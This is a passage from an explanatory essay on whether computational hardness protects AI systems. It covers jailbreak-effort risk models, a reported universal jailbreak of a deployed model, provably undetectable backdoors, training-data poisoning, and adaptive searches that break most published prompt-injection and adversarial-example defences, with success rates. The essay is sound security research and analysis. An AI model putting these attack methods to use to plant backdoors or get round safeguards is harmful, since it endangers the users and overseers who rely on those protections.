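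| Situation | Time spent on evasion | Expected damage per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | $30 million | – |
| Unprotected assistant | None | $300 million | $270 million |
| Safeguarded assistant | 15 hours per answer | $75 million | $45 million |
| After a better jailbreak | 5 hours per answer | $150 million | $120 million |
| After a universal jailbreak | 7 hours, once | $295 million | $265 million |

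If the developer's limit is $50 million a year, the safeguarded assistant passes by a small margin. It would fail if evasion really took less than 13.75 hours per answer, and a red team's estimate could easily be off by that margin.

The last row shows why the time to a first jailbreak can be misleading. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one and more than seven hours for the other. That is a big improvement, but someone who plans to spend three months on an attack can spend seven hours on a jailbreak and then get every answer without further effort. AISI expects novices to need far longer than experts. Clymer and colleagues also count on banned accounts and daily retraining of the safeguards to force misusers to start again. The safety case therefore depends on how often misusers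 have to evade the safeguards anew, as well as on how much effort it takes each time.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and admit that some of its assumptions are false, including that the number of attempts stays fixed. An easier route to success might attract more people. They argue that developers can compensate by choosing cautious values, but experts may not know enough to say which values are cautious. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies a similar method to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and finds too little evidence to support a numerical threshold for biological weapons.

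### When somebody finds a better attack

An estimate of how much effort an attack takes can account only for the attacks known at the time of the test. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so any estimate based on how long people need to find one by hand could be far too high. Cryptographers can choose a key long enough to leave a margin for gradual improvements in attacks, but nobody knows how to build a similar margin into a jailbreak filter.

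Defenders reply that the estimate needs to hold only until they notice the new attack and respond, just as a safe needs to resist a burglar only until the guard arrives. Clymer and colleagues would keep the red team working after release and pay outsiders for jailbreaks. If the estimated risk were projected to exceed the limit, the developer would have a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden discovery of a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because misusers still had months of work to do. They do not resolve the case where a jailbreak lets someone do serious harm within days, which would leave the developer too little time to respond.

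Developers can fix some flaws quickly. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, after a US government testing centre found them. Claude Fable 5 is a less reassuring example. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), testers spent thousands of hours on the model's safeguards before its launch in June 2026 without finding a universal jailbreak. Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon and other companies found a way to extract information useful for cyberattacks. The think tank CNAS (2026) says that Anthropic did not fix the jailbreak immediately and that its severity is still in dispute. On 12 June, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw the model from all customers.

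By 1 July the model was back with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That response would fit within the one month that Clymer and colleagues allow, but it meant cutting off every legitimate user, and the 99 per cent applies to a single technique. Anthropic and several other companies have since proposed a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Two of the scale's four measures are ease of discovery and ease of use in an attack (Quartz, 2026), so it partly reflects how much effort a jailbreak takes.

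Developers also have to hear about a jailbreak before they can fix it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36 per cent of 264 AI vendors offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that the few reward programmes often bind researchers to secrecy. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated response. A criminal who finds a jailbreak has no reason to report it, so the developer has to spot it in use or buy it on the black market.

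None of this helps with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can cheaply strip out the safeguards, and the developer can't patch copies it doesn't control. AISI therefore claims only that safeguards on the leading closed models delay cheap and widespread misuse, giving society an "adaptation buffer". In July 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For cyberattacks, the buffer may therefore last only a few months, and its value depends on how many vulnerable systems people fix in that time.

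## The case that computational limits hurt the defender more

Computationally hard problems obstruct anyone who lacks the secret key, often including the defender. The defender has to train the model, inspect it if an outsider built it, and test it before release, all with limited computing power. Theorists have proved that training and inspection can be infeasible even where the attack is easy, and testing faces a similar limit. Most replies to this view propose ways for the defender to avoid the infeasible step.

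### Robust classifiers that no efficient learner can find

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why classifiers have adversarial examples: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too many training examples, finding one takes too much computing time even with enough examples, or researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet.

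People recognise photographs reliably despite small changes, which counts against the first reason. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn prove a theorem that counts against the second. If one of $N$ candidate classifiers is robust, a learner with unlimited computing power can test each candidate on the training examples under the worst permitted changes and keep the best. The number of examples needed grows only with $\log N$, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles the number of examples, but the learner still has to test all $N$ candidates.

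Their main result is a classification task in which computation is the obstacle to robustness. A learner can quickly find a simple linear rule that separates the two classes of unaltered inputs. With unlimited time, it could also find a robust classifier from a modest number of examples. But a learner that relies on statistical queries, which ask for the average of some quantity over all the data, needs exponentially many of them to resist even tiny changes to the inputs. Most learning algorithms, including gradient descent, can work from such averages alone. The result needs no hardness assumption, but it doesn't cover algorithms that look at individual examples.

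In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) extended the result to every efficient algorithm. They assume that nobody can efficiently tell squares from certain non-squares in arithmetic modulo a product of two unknown primes. Anyone who knows the primes can classify the inputs in their task, but a learner sees only examples. Degwekar and colleagues noticed that the only known efficient classifier for this task tolerates just a constant number of changed bits, however long the input, and they built tasks without this weakness.

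One of their tasks uses a pseudorandom function $F_k$, which returns a single bit. Anyone with the key $k$ can compute it, but to everyone else its values look like coin tosses. The inputs are

$$\text{label 0: }\big(0,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,\,F_k(x))\big)\qquad\text{label 1: }\big(1,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,\,1-F_k(x))\big),$$

where $x$ is random and "Encode" is an error-correcting code. A learner soon notices that the first bit gives the label. If an attacker overwrites that bit, the label depends on whether the last encoded bit equals $F_k(x)$, and without $k$ no efficient learner does noticeably better than a coin toss. A classifier with $k$ written into it can decode the rest of the input and recover the label, even after an attacker changes an eighth of all the bits. A short, fast and very robust program therefore exists, but no efficient learner can find it from examples.

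The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. Garg and colleagues protect a classifier with digital signatures, which require the same assumption. Anyone who relies on those signatures must therefore accept that some robust classifiers are impossible to learn in practice.

Degwekar and colleagues also describe tasks for which robust classifiers exist but all take too long to run. These tasks require only functions that efficient programs can't predict better than chance, not a cryptographic assumption.

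### The win-win argument

These results don't show that photographs are hard to learn robustly, and Degwekar and colleagues argue that they probably aren't, using a converse to their own result. Suppose a task has an efficient robust classifier that no efficient learner can find. If an attacker alters examples from both classes, the robust classifier can still tell the two altered collections apart, but an efficient learner can't. One can build a one-way function from two such collections. If the task has certain natural properties, it also yields a weak form of public-key encryption.

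So either people can learn robust classifiers efficiently, or they get new cryptography. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if image classification yielded cryptography. They offer the optimistic reading that an efficient learner can find a robust classifier for any natural task that has one, and researchers just need to discover the algorithm.

This reading depends on how surprising one finds the alternative. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so finding another one in a set of photographs would be odd but wouldn't contradict anything. A one-way function is also of little use to someone who needs a classifier for a car.

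As Degwekar and colleagues point out, the theorem also covers only an extreme kind of hardness, in which a single efficient attacker reduces every learnable classifier to guessing. CIFAR-10 does not look hard in this sense. Guessing among ten labels is right 10 per cent of the time, while one of the exactly verified networks keeps 35.5 per cent accuracy against any attack within a budget of 8/255. The win-win theorem does not settle whether any efficient learner can raise that figure to 90 per cent, which a developer would want to know.

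### Flaws that no efficient inspection finds

Many organisations use models that somebody else trained. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on applications it withheld from training. But the company may have planted a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets anyone with a secret key turn a refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application. The paper proves two theorems about whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

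In one theorem, the bank can query the model but not look inside it. If one-way functions exist, then for every training method there is a flawed version of the resulting model that passes every efficient test based only on queries. The bank cannot find even one input on which the flawed model and the original differ. Seeing some of the altered applications would not help the bank produce new ones.

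In the other theorem, the bank has all the weights and the training data, and still no efficient inspection can tell the flawed model from an honestly trained one. This is a much stronger result, but it covers only two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random features. The proof for one kind assumes that standard lattice problems are hard, and the proof for the other assumes that a faint pattern planted in random data is hard to detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and do not extend it to deep networks trained in the usual way.

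In both theorems, the defender rather than the attacker would have to solve the hard problem. The dishonest company also controls the equivalent of key length, so it can make inspection much harder with little extra effort.

The stronger theorem also limits what a fast verifier can certify. Suppose every input to the flawed network has an adversarial example within the budget, so a sound verifier never certifies any of that network's inputs. If a fast, sound verifier often certified inputs to the honest network, the bank could run it to tell the two networks apart, which the theorem rules out. So a fast, sound verifier can certify almost none of the honest network's inputs, even if that network is perfectly robust.

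The same reasoning shows how defenders can protect themselves. Some training methods produce networks that a fast verifier can usually certify, such as the Lipschitz networks of Hu and colleagues. Nobody can hide a flaw of this kind inside the certified radius of such a network, because the network would lose its certificates and the bank would notice. The protection extends only to that radius, which is small for these networks.

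Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider other remedies, and each has a gap:

- The company could prove cryptographically that it ran an agreed training algorithm. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those alone can be enough. The bank could supply them itself. But producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training, and there is no agreed algorithm to check if the bank hired the company for its expertise.
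- The bank could train the model a little further and hope to erase the flaw. But every network has an equivalent one of similar size that gradient descent leaves completely unchanged, so a dishonest company could deliver that one.
- The bank could use randomized smoothing. This works if the noise is larger than the change that activates the flaw. A company that knows how much noise the bank will add can plan for a larger change.

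### Inputs that testers cannot produce

Even a developer who trains the model honestly has to test it, and can use only inputs that somebody is able to produce. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that random spot checks miss wrong behaviour on inputs that are rare in the data. A tester with more computing power can try more of these rare inputs or search for failures.

Testing before release helps much less with inputs that are easy to recognise but hard to produce, such as next year's news or the solution to a puzzle that no one has solved. A model may encounter such inputs after its release and may easily recognise them as genuine. If it behaves badly on them, testing beforehand will not reveal this. The developer has to finish testing by some date, while the attacker can wait and use whatever information and computers exist later.

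A certificate covers inputs that nobody has produced, but only those close to an input the defender already has. Defenders can instead certify each input when it arrives, as smoothing allows, or screen it with a filter. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under a cryptographic assumption, some models have harmful prompts that cannot be distinguished from harmless ones by any filter that runs much faster than the model.

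### Removing a flaw without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender can remove a flaw that no inspection would find, much as washing your hands removes germs you can't see. The approach builds on program self-correction, a technique from the 1980s for getting right answers out of a program that is wrong on some inputs.

The textbook case is a linear rule. Let the inputs be strings of bits, and let the correct label $f(x)$ be 1 if an odd number of ones stand in certain positions and 0 otherwise. Write $x+r$ for the string that has a 1 wherever $x$ and $r$ differ. Then for every $x$ and $r$

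$$f(x)=f(x+r)+f(r)\pmod 2.$$

For example, suppose only the first and third positions count, and let $x=1011$ and $r=0110$, so $x+r=1101$. Then $f(x+r)=1$ and $f(r)=1$, and their sum modulo 2 is 0, which equals $f(x)$.

Now suppose that the defender has a model that is wrong on 5 per cent of all strings, and that an attacker chose which ones. The attacker also picks the string $x$ that the defender has to label, and has made sure that the model is wrong about it. The defender does the following:

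1. Draw a random string $r$.
2. Ask the model to label $x+r$ and $r$, but never $x$ itself.
3. Add the two answers modulo 2 and count the result as one vote.
4. Repeat with a fresh $r$ until there are 21 votes, and go with the majority.

The string $r$ is equally likely to be any string. So is $x+r$, because adding a fixed $x$ only reorders the strings. The model therefore has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about each. A vote can be wrong only if at least one of the two answers is, so it is wrong at most 10 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least 11 of the 21 independent votes are, and the probability of that is at most

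$$\sum_{k=11}^{21}\binom{21}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{21-k}\approx1.4\times10^{-6}.$$

A model that was wrong on one string in twenty now gives a wrong label about 1.4 times in a million, and this holds for every string, including those the attacker cares about most. With 41 votes, the error rate drops to about 4 in 100 billion. Doubling the defender's work thus makes failure tens of thousands of times less likely, much as cryptographers gain security by using longer keys.

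No step relies on a computationally hard problem, so the guarantee holds even against an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the method. The only condition is that the attacker must fix the model and $x$ before the defender draws $r$. The defender therefore needs a fixed copy of the model, since a provider who runs it on their own servers could change its answers between queries. The defender also needs to know the error rate, but about 2,000 labelled strings are enough to estimate a rate of 5 per cent to within one percentage point.

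A defender may need to rescue a suspect model because training a new one may be infeasible. Cryptographers believe that no efficient learner can find a rule of this kind from examples if some of the labels are wrong at random. Someone who can query a mostly correct model, however, can find the rule easily.

Self-correction also works well against the flaws that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe. To stay hidden, such a flaw must affect very few of the inputs the model normally sees, so a method that queries random inputs will almost never hit it. Randomized smoothing lacks this advantage because all its queries stay close to $x$. An attacker who wants a wrong answer there can corrupt the model's answers across the whole neighbourhood of $x$ without noticeably reducing overall accuracy.

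### What the true labels have to look like

The defender no longer has to assume anything about the attacker's computing power, but does have to assume that the correct labels follow, at least approximately, a rule with a suitable structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues treat this as their only security assumption, and regard it as reasonable because the labels come from nature rather than the attacker.

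The results cover three kinds of rule, with inputs drawn uniformly. For one kind, which includes shallow decision trees on $n$ bits, the defender can produce an entire clean model whose behaviour hardly depends on the suspect one. For trees of depth $\log_2 n$ this takes polynomial time, whereas the standard way to learn such a tree from scratch takes about $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps, or $10^{30}$ for 1,000 bits. But the suspect model must already be extremely accurate. At 1,000 bits, the theorem applies only if the model is wrong on at most about 3 inputs in 100 million.

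The other two kinds are linear and polynomial functions of real numbers, where the textbook method fails because $x+r$ may lie outside the region the model covers. For a linear function, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues pick two random points on a line through $x$, each uniformly distributed on its own. They query the model at both points and extend the straight line through its values to $x$. For a polynomial of degree $d$, they pick $d+1$ such points and fit a polynomial to the model's values. In both cases they repeat the procedure and take the median. The number of queries does not depend on how many numbers the input contains, and the defender needs no labelled examples.

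In high dimensions, however, these points tend to lie far from $x$, so small errors at the points become larger errors at $x$. The basic method needs a model that is accurate to $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs to get within $\delta$ of the right value of a linear function. For a CIFAR-10 image, where $n = 3{,}072$, the model must be about 61,000 times more accurate than the result. A refined version reduces this factor if the noise in the true labels is harmless. For polynomials of degree $d$, the factor grows to roughly $(nd^2)^d$.

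Photographs do not seem to have any structure of this kind. Adding a random image to a picture of a frog gives static, which a classifier cannot label reliably, and nobody knows a rule that combines the labels of two such images into "frog". Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that if the labels follow no pattern at all, querying the suspect model is no better than collecting fresh examples. They leave open whether broader families of rules, common in real data, allow self-correction.

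### Correcting an answer and flagging an input

In the parity example, correcting the model's labels also lets the defender detect attacks. If an attacker submits a string on which the model is wrong, the corrected label will almost certainly differ from the model's own. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) study how far this connection between correction and detection holds when the trainer is honest and the attacker only chooses inputs.

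In their game, a trainer learns a model from $K$ examples and publishes it. An attacker who has far fewer examples studies the model and submits a batch of inputs. A defender who relies on detection must either flag the batch or accept the published model's answers. A defender who relies on mitigation may also compute new answers, using fresh examples that the attacker has not seen. Both kinds of defender must let ordinary inputs through.

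For classification, anyone who has one of these defences can build the other. A detector can run the mitigation procedure and flag the batch if too many of the new answers differ from the published model's. Each input has only one right label, so two sets of mostly right answers must mostly agree.

This fails for models that generate text, because a request for a poem has many good answers and two good models will rarely write the same one. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task in which mitigation works and detection cannot. The task has questions of varying difficulty. The attacker can obtain questions slightly too hard for the published model, and encryption hides how hard a question is, so a detector can't pick them out. The mitigating defender can answer these questions after using about $\sqrt K$ fresh examples to become slightly stronger than the published model, where $K$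 is the number of examples used in training. For a million training examples, that is about a thousand more, ignoring constants. Detection fails even if the defender draws more examples than the trainer did and the attacker sees only a handful.

The proof assumes three advanced cryptographic tools, including encryption that lets people compute on data without decrypting it. Gluch and Goldwasser built the task for the proof, and nobody has shown that chatbots face anything like it. Still, the result shows that hardness assumptions can rule out detection but leave mitigation possible. Developers who put all their effort into spotting jailbreaks may be taking on a harder problem than necessary. However, the mitigating defender needs data that the attacker lacks, and a developer who has already trained on everything available may not have any.

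### Flaws that enter through training data

An attacker who cannot touch the training code may still be able to slip examples into the training data, which researchers call poisoning. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether a flaw planted this way can be as hard to uncover as a cryptographic key. The flaw is a secret rule that decides which inputs trigger bad behaviour. A defender who knows the rule can block all of those inputs, including ones the attacker has not used yet.

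Kaneko argues that such a rule cannot have cryptographic protection if it reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The flaw works only if training on those examples produces a model that follows the rule on new inputs, which means the training procedure has learned the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and do just as well. So the defender can learn any rule the attacker can install this way, even if the rule contains a hidden key.

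In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, Kaneko used two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. The first rule, which is easy to learn, depended on the number in one secret position. The second, which gradient-based training fails to learn, depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker and the defender had the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers each.

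| Rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Three published attacks | 79–90% | 80–88% |

With the weighted sum, the poisoned models correctly separated 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples but did no better on new ones than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they had memorised the examples without learning the rule.

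The theorem is consistent with the work of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, in which flaws enter through direct changes to the model or through the random numbers used in training. Kaneko also discusses a game by Paul Christiano and colleagues in which the attacker chooses the flawed function directly. In that game, defenders can protect every class of functions that can be learned efficiently, but under a strong assumption about hiding how programs work, they cannot protect polynomial-size programs in general. A poisoner is weaker than this attacker because ordinary training has to be able to find the flawed function.

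Kaneko's theorem assumes the defender already has labelled examples, but getting them is the difficult part for a real defender. In the experiment with number lists, half of all inputs were triggers. If only one input in a million were a trigger, a defender would have to search about 10 billion ordinary inputs to collect 10,000 triggers, and would still have to recognise them.

Kaneko also tried a tool that searches a poisoned model for likely triggers, using rules that require every string in a set to appear. The resulting labels were as good as true ones for rules with one or two strings. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95 per cent accuracy even with 10,000 examples. For defenders who cannot collect representative triggers, Kaneko suggests removing the backdoor without detecting it, which works only if the true labels have the right structure.

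## Whether the models in use are hard to attack

Garg and colleagues made adversarial examples hard to find by adding signatures to the inputs. Inputs to models in ordinary use have no such signatures, so a computational guarantee for these models needs some other hard problem that an attacker must solve to find adversarial examples.

### Small error regions are close to almost everything

Suppose a classifier takes strings of 10,000 fair coin flips, written as ones and zeros, and is wrong whenever a string has more than 5,082 ones, as about 5 per cent of strings do. Almost all strings have close to 5,000 ones, so turning 200 zeros into ones, which changes 2 per cent of the bits, is enough to cause an error for 99 per cent of strings.

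If an input has $n$ independent parts, any set containing a reasonable share of all inputs lies within roughly $\sqrt n$ changes of almost every input. Mathematicians call this *concentration of measure*. A classifier with a 5 per cent error rate on such inputs therefore has adversarial examples near almost all of them.

This doesn't show an attacker how to find one. An attacker who knows the rule in the example can change zeros to ones, but one who doesn't know it and flips 200 random bits of a typical string succeeds about once in a billion tries, because the flips mostly cancel out. It was therefore possible that a more complicated error region would be too hard for any efficient attacker to reach.

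### An attack that finds them

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that a classifier is never computationally hard to attack when its inputs come from a product distribution. In such a distribution, the $n$ coordinates of an input are independent, though each may follow its own distribution. They measure the distance between two inputs by the number of coordinates that differ. The attacker doesn't need the classifier's weights, but can query it, look up correct labels and draw fresh inputs.

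The attacker goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, they estimate the chance that the classifier would be wrong if somebody redrew all the later coordinates at random. This chance starts at the classifier's ordinary error rate, $\mu$. With a small threshold $\tau$, the rule is as follows:

1. If some value of the current coordinate would raise the chance by at least $\tau$, use that value.
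2. Otherwise, if the actual value would lower the chance by at least $\tau$, replace it with one that doesn't lower it.
3. Otherwise, leave the coordinate alone.

After the last coordinate there is nothing left to redraw, so the chance is either 0 or 1, and 1 means that the attack has succeeded. Each coordinate the attacker leaves alone moves the chance by less than $\tau$, and on average these moves don't lower it. Their ups and downs add up to only about $\tau\sqrt n$, so if $\tau$ is somewhat smaller than $\mu/\sqrt n$, they are very unlikely to bring the chance down to 0. Each change gains at least $\tau$ compared with doing nothing, and the chance can't exceed 1, so the attacker makes at most about $1/\tau$ changes on average. To raise the error rate from $\mu$ to $\rho$, the average number of changes is at most

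$$b=\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n\,\ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}.$$

The theorem covers every classifier, but its bounds are weak at realistic sizes. In the coin example, it guarantees only that an attacker can raise the error rate from 5 to 99 per cent by changing at most about 9,200 of the 10,000 bits. The proven running time grows as $n^{12}$, which is $10^{48}$ for 10,000 bits, more than the number of possible 128-bit keys. This is a loose upper bound, so the attack probably runs much faster.

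Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, reduced the number of changes to the best possible, up to a constant factor. Their attacker considers ratios instead of differences. If a coordinate cuts the chance of an error from 5 to 0.1 per cent, the loss is only 4.9 percentage points, but the attack has become fifty times less likely to succeed. The new attacker acts whenever a coordinate could raise the chance by a factor of $e^\lambda$ or would lower it by that factor. The logarithm of the chance has to rise from $\ln\mu$ to 0. Each change contributes at least $\lambda$, and the other coordinates lose at most $\lambda^2/2$ each on average. The expected number of changes $T$ therefore satisfies

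$$\lambda T\le\ln\frac1\mu+\frac{n\lambda^2}{2},\qquad\text{and the best choice of }\lambda\text{ gives}\qquad T\le\sqrt{2n\ln\frac1\mu}.$$

In the coin example, the attacker needs 245 changes. If the classifier were wrong on only one string in a million, the number would rise only to 526. These figures assume that the attacker knows every probability exactly. Estimating the probabilities takes more time, especially when errors are rare, and multiplies the number of changes by a constant factor. Etesami and colleagues also extended the result to Gaussian inputs under the ℓ1 distance.

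### Why photographs and text fall outside the theorem

The pixels of a photograph are not independent. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and an image with independently drawn pixels looks like static.

Applying the theorem to frogs instead of errors also shows that photographs don't concentrate this strongly. A tenth of CIFAR-10 images show frogs. If the 3,072 colour values in an image were independent, changing about 119 of them would on average be enough to turn a photograph into one that people would correctly call a frog. But altering 40 pixels, which contain about that many values, can't turn a truck into a frog.

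In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues developed a way to estimate concentration from samples of real images. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), they found that concentration explains only a small part of image classifiers' vulnerability. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) questioned the accuracy of those estimates, but its better method supported the same conclusion. This leaves open the possibility of robust image classifiers. It also means that nobody has used concentration to prove that attackers can always find adversarial examples for current classifiers.

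How distance is measured matters too. The theorem lets the attacker set each changed coordinate to any value, and Garg and colleagues point out that it does not cover distances such as ℓ∞. The theorem also does not apply to their own signed inputs, because a signature depends on the rest of the input.

Each word in a text depends on the words before it. Etesami and colleagues cover processes of this kind, but in their version everything after a changed part is redrawn to fit the change. For a text, the attacker would alter one word and let the author continue differently from there. The attacker intervenes only a few times, but the result may have little in common with the original.

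The theorem does apply to real data when the attacker tampers with training. Although the pixels within a photograph depend on each other, the photographs in a training set can be independent draws, so each one counts as a coordinate. If a model trained on 50,000 random images has a 5 per cent chance of getting a particular photograph wrong, then by the formula above an attacker could make this error almost certain by replacing about 550 of the training images with other correctly labelled ones. But to choose the replacements, the attacker would have to train a great many models, which would take far too much computation if the models were large.

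### Image defences that hid their gradients

For real models, the main evidence is a long list of defences that seemed hard to attack until somebody tried a different method. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were said to resist attackers with full access to the network but had no proof. Seven masked their gradients by adding a step with no usable gradient, adding randomness, or using such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

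None of this removed the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues replaced the awkward steps with smooth approximations, averaged over the randomness or rewrote the computation, and then searched with gradients as usual. They broke six of the seven defences completely, reducing accuracy to between 0 and 9 per cent, and partly broke the seventh. The other two defences trained on adversarial examples. One of them, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to what its designers had reported. The study took every paper that met its criteria, so it gives a fairer picture than a selection of weak defences would.

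Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masked gradients. One is that random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none. Other researchers then treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that the signs miss some cases of masked gradients.

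By 2020, designers tested nearly all new defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, selected thirteen defences that illustrated different ideas and broke all of them using well-known tools. One defence had detected 71.4 per cent of attacks in its designers' tests but none of the new ones.

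Another of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then make the network's scores jump, so the gradient doesn't show how the scores change beyond the next jump. Combined with training on adversarial examples, the defence seemed to keep 50.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attackers could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the overall slope of the scores from 20,000 random points around the image, and their attack cut accuracy to 0.16 per cent. Training on adversarial examples alone keeps accuracy at almost 50 per cent, so adding the defence made the network much easier to attack, though it had seemed slightly more robust.

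### Twelve defences for language models

The same thing happened with language models. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The defences work by adding instructions to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, filtering inputs or outputs with a second model, or adding a secret check that should fail when an instruction has been injected.

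The attackers also came in four kinds:

- **Gradient search.** The researchers consider this unreliable for text and used it on only one defence, where it succeeded 96 per cent of the time.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model proposes attacks and learns from its scores. It succeeded in 98 per cent of cases against the same defence, and in every case against two others.
- **Evolutionary search.** A language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries for each scenario.
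- **People.** More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve defences. The table shows the results of evolutionary search on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which the attacker hides instructions in the data that an AI agent reads. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with AgentDojo. The number of queries is the median for successful attacks.

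| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Queries, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
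| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

These defences create little work for the attacker, as measured by queries. Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of a prompt, adds one query to the attack. PIGuard, a filter, raises the median number of queries from 13 to 46 but also cuts the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes from 74 to 39 per cent. GPT-5 Mini resisted attack better than Gemini. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without a defence, but search succeeded in about half to four-fifths of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would raise those success rates.

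People broke all 29 of the scenarios that both they and search attempted, and search broke 69 per cent. The comparison favours people, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, while search had one run. The best participant among those who tried all 29 broke 75 per cent.

### Tests in 2026

Later tests mostly confirm that fixed attacks understate the danger. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences on Qwen3-4B, a small model. On average, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8 per cent of the time. The gap was about half as large on another small model.

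*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations meant to stop a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that worked was ordinary program code that checks each response before the user sees it. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of defences, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted data, because most of their attacks could not succeed against such defences. These defences suit only some tasks, but they don't depend on the model being hard to fool.

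Newer models seem harder to attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66 per cent at the largest query budget tested. An attacker therefore still gains a lot by paying for more queries, whereas a cipher with a 128-bit key is just as safe in practice against an attacker with a thousand times the usual budget.

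### What a failed attack shows

A hardness claim covers every algorithm that runs within some limit, but a failed gradient attack shows only that one algorithm, with one set of starting points and settings, did not find an adversarial example. *RAISED* (2026) proposes a defence against prompt injection and tests it with an automated attack that improves by learning from partial successes. In most configurations, the attack had no partial successes to learn from. The paper does not count this in the defence's favour, stating that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

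Cryptographers also treat failed attacks as evidence of security, but they rely on a few problems that many people have studied for decades. Each new AI defence poses a new problem that often only its designers have tried to solve.

The broken defences were easy to attack, and their designers failed to detect this in testing, but that doesn't prove that every model is easy to attack. Exact verification gives a more direct answer for small networks. For example, the best verifier in the 2026 competition left only 6.6 per cent of images undecided for the narrower CIFAR-10 network. At most that share can have adversarial examples within the perturbation budget that the verifier failed to find, so the difficulty of finding an attack could protect few of the images. Nobody can compute such a limit for large language models this way.

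### What a hardness claim would have to state

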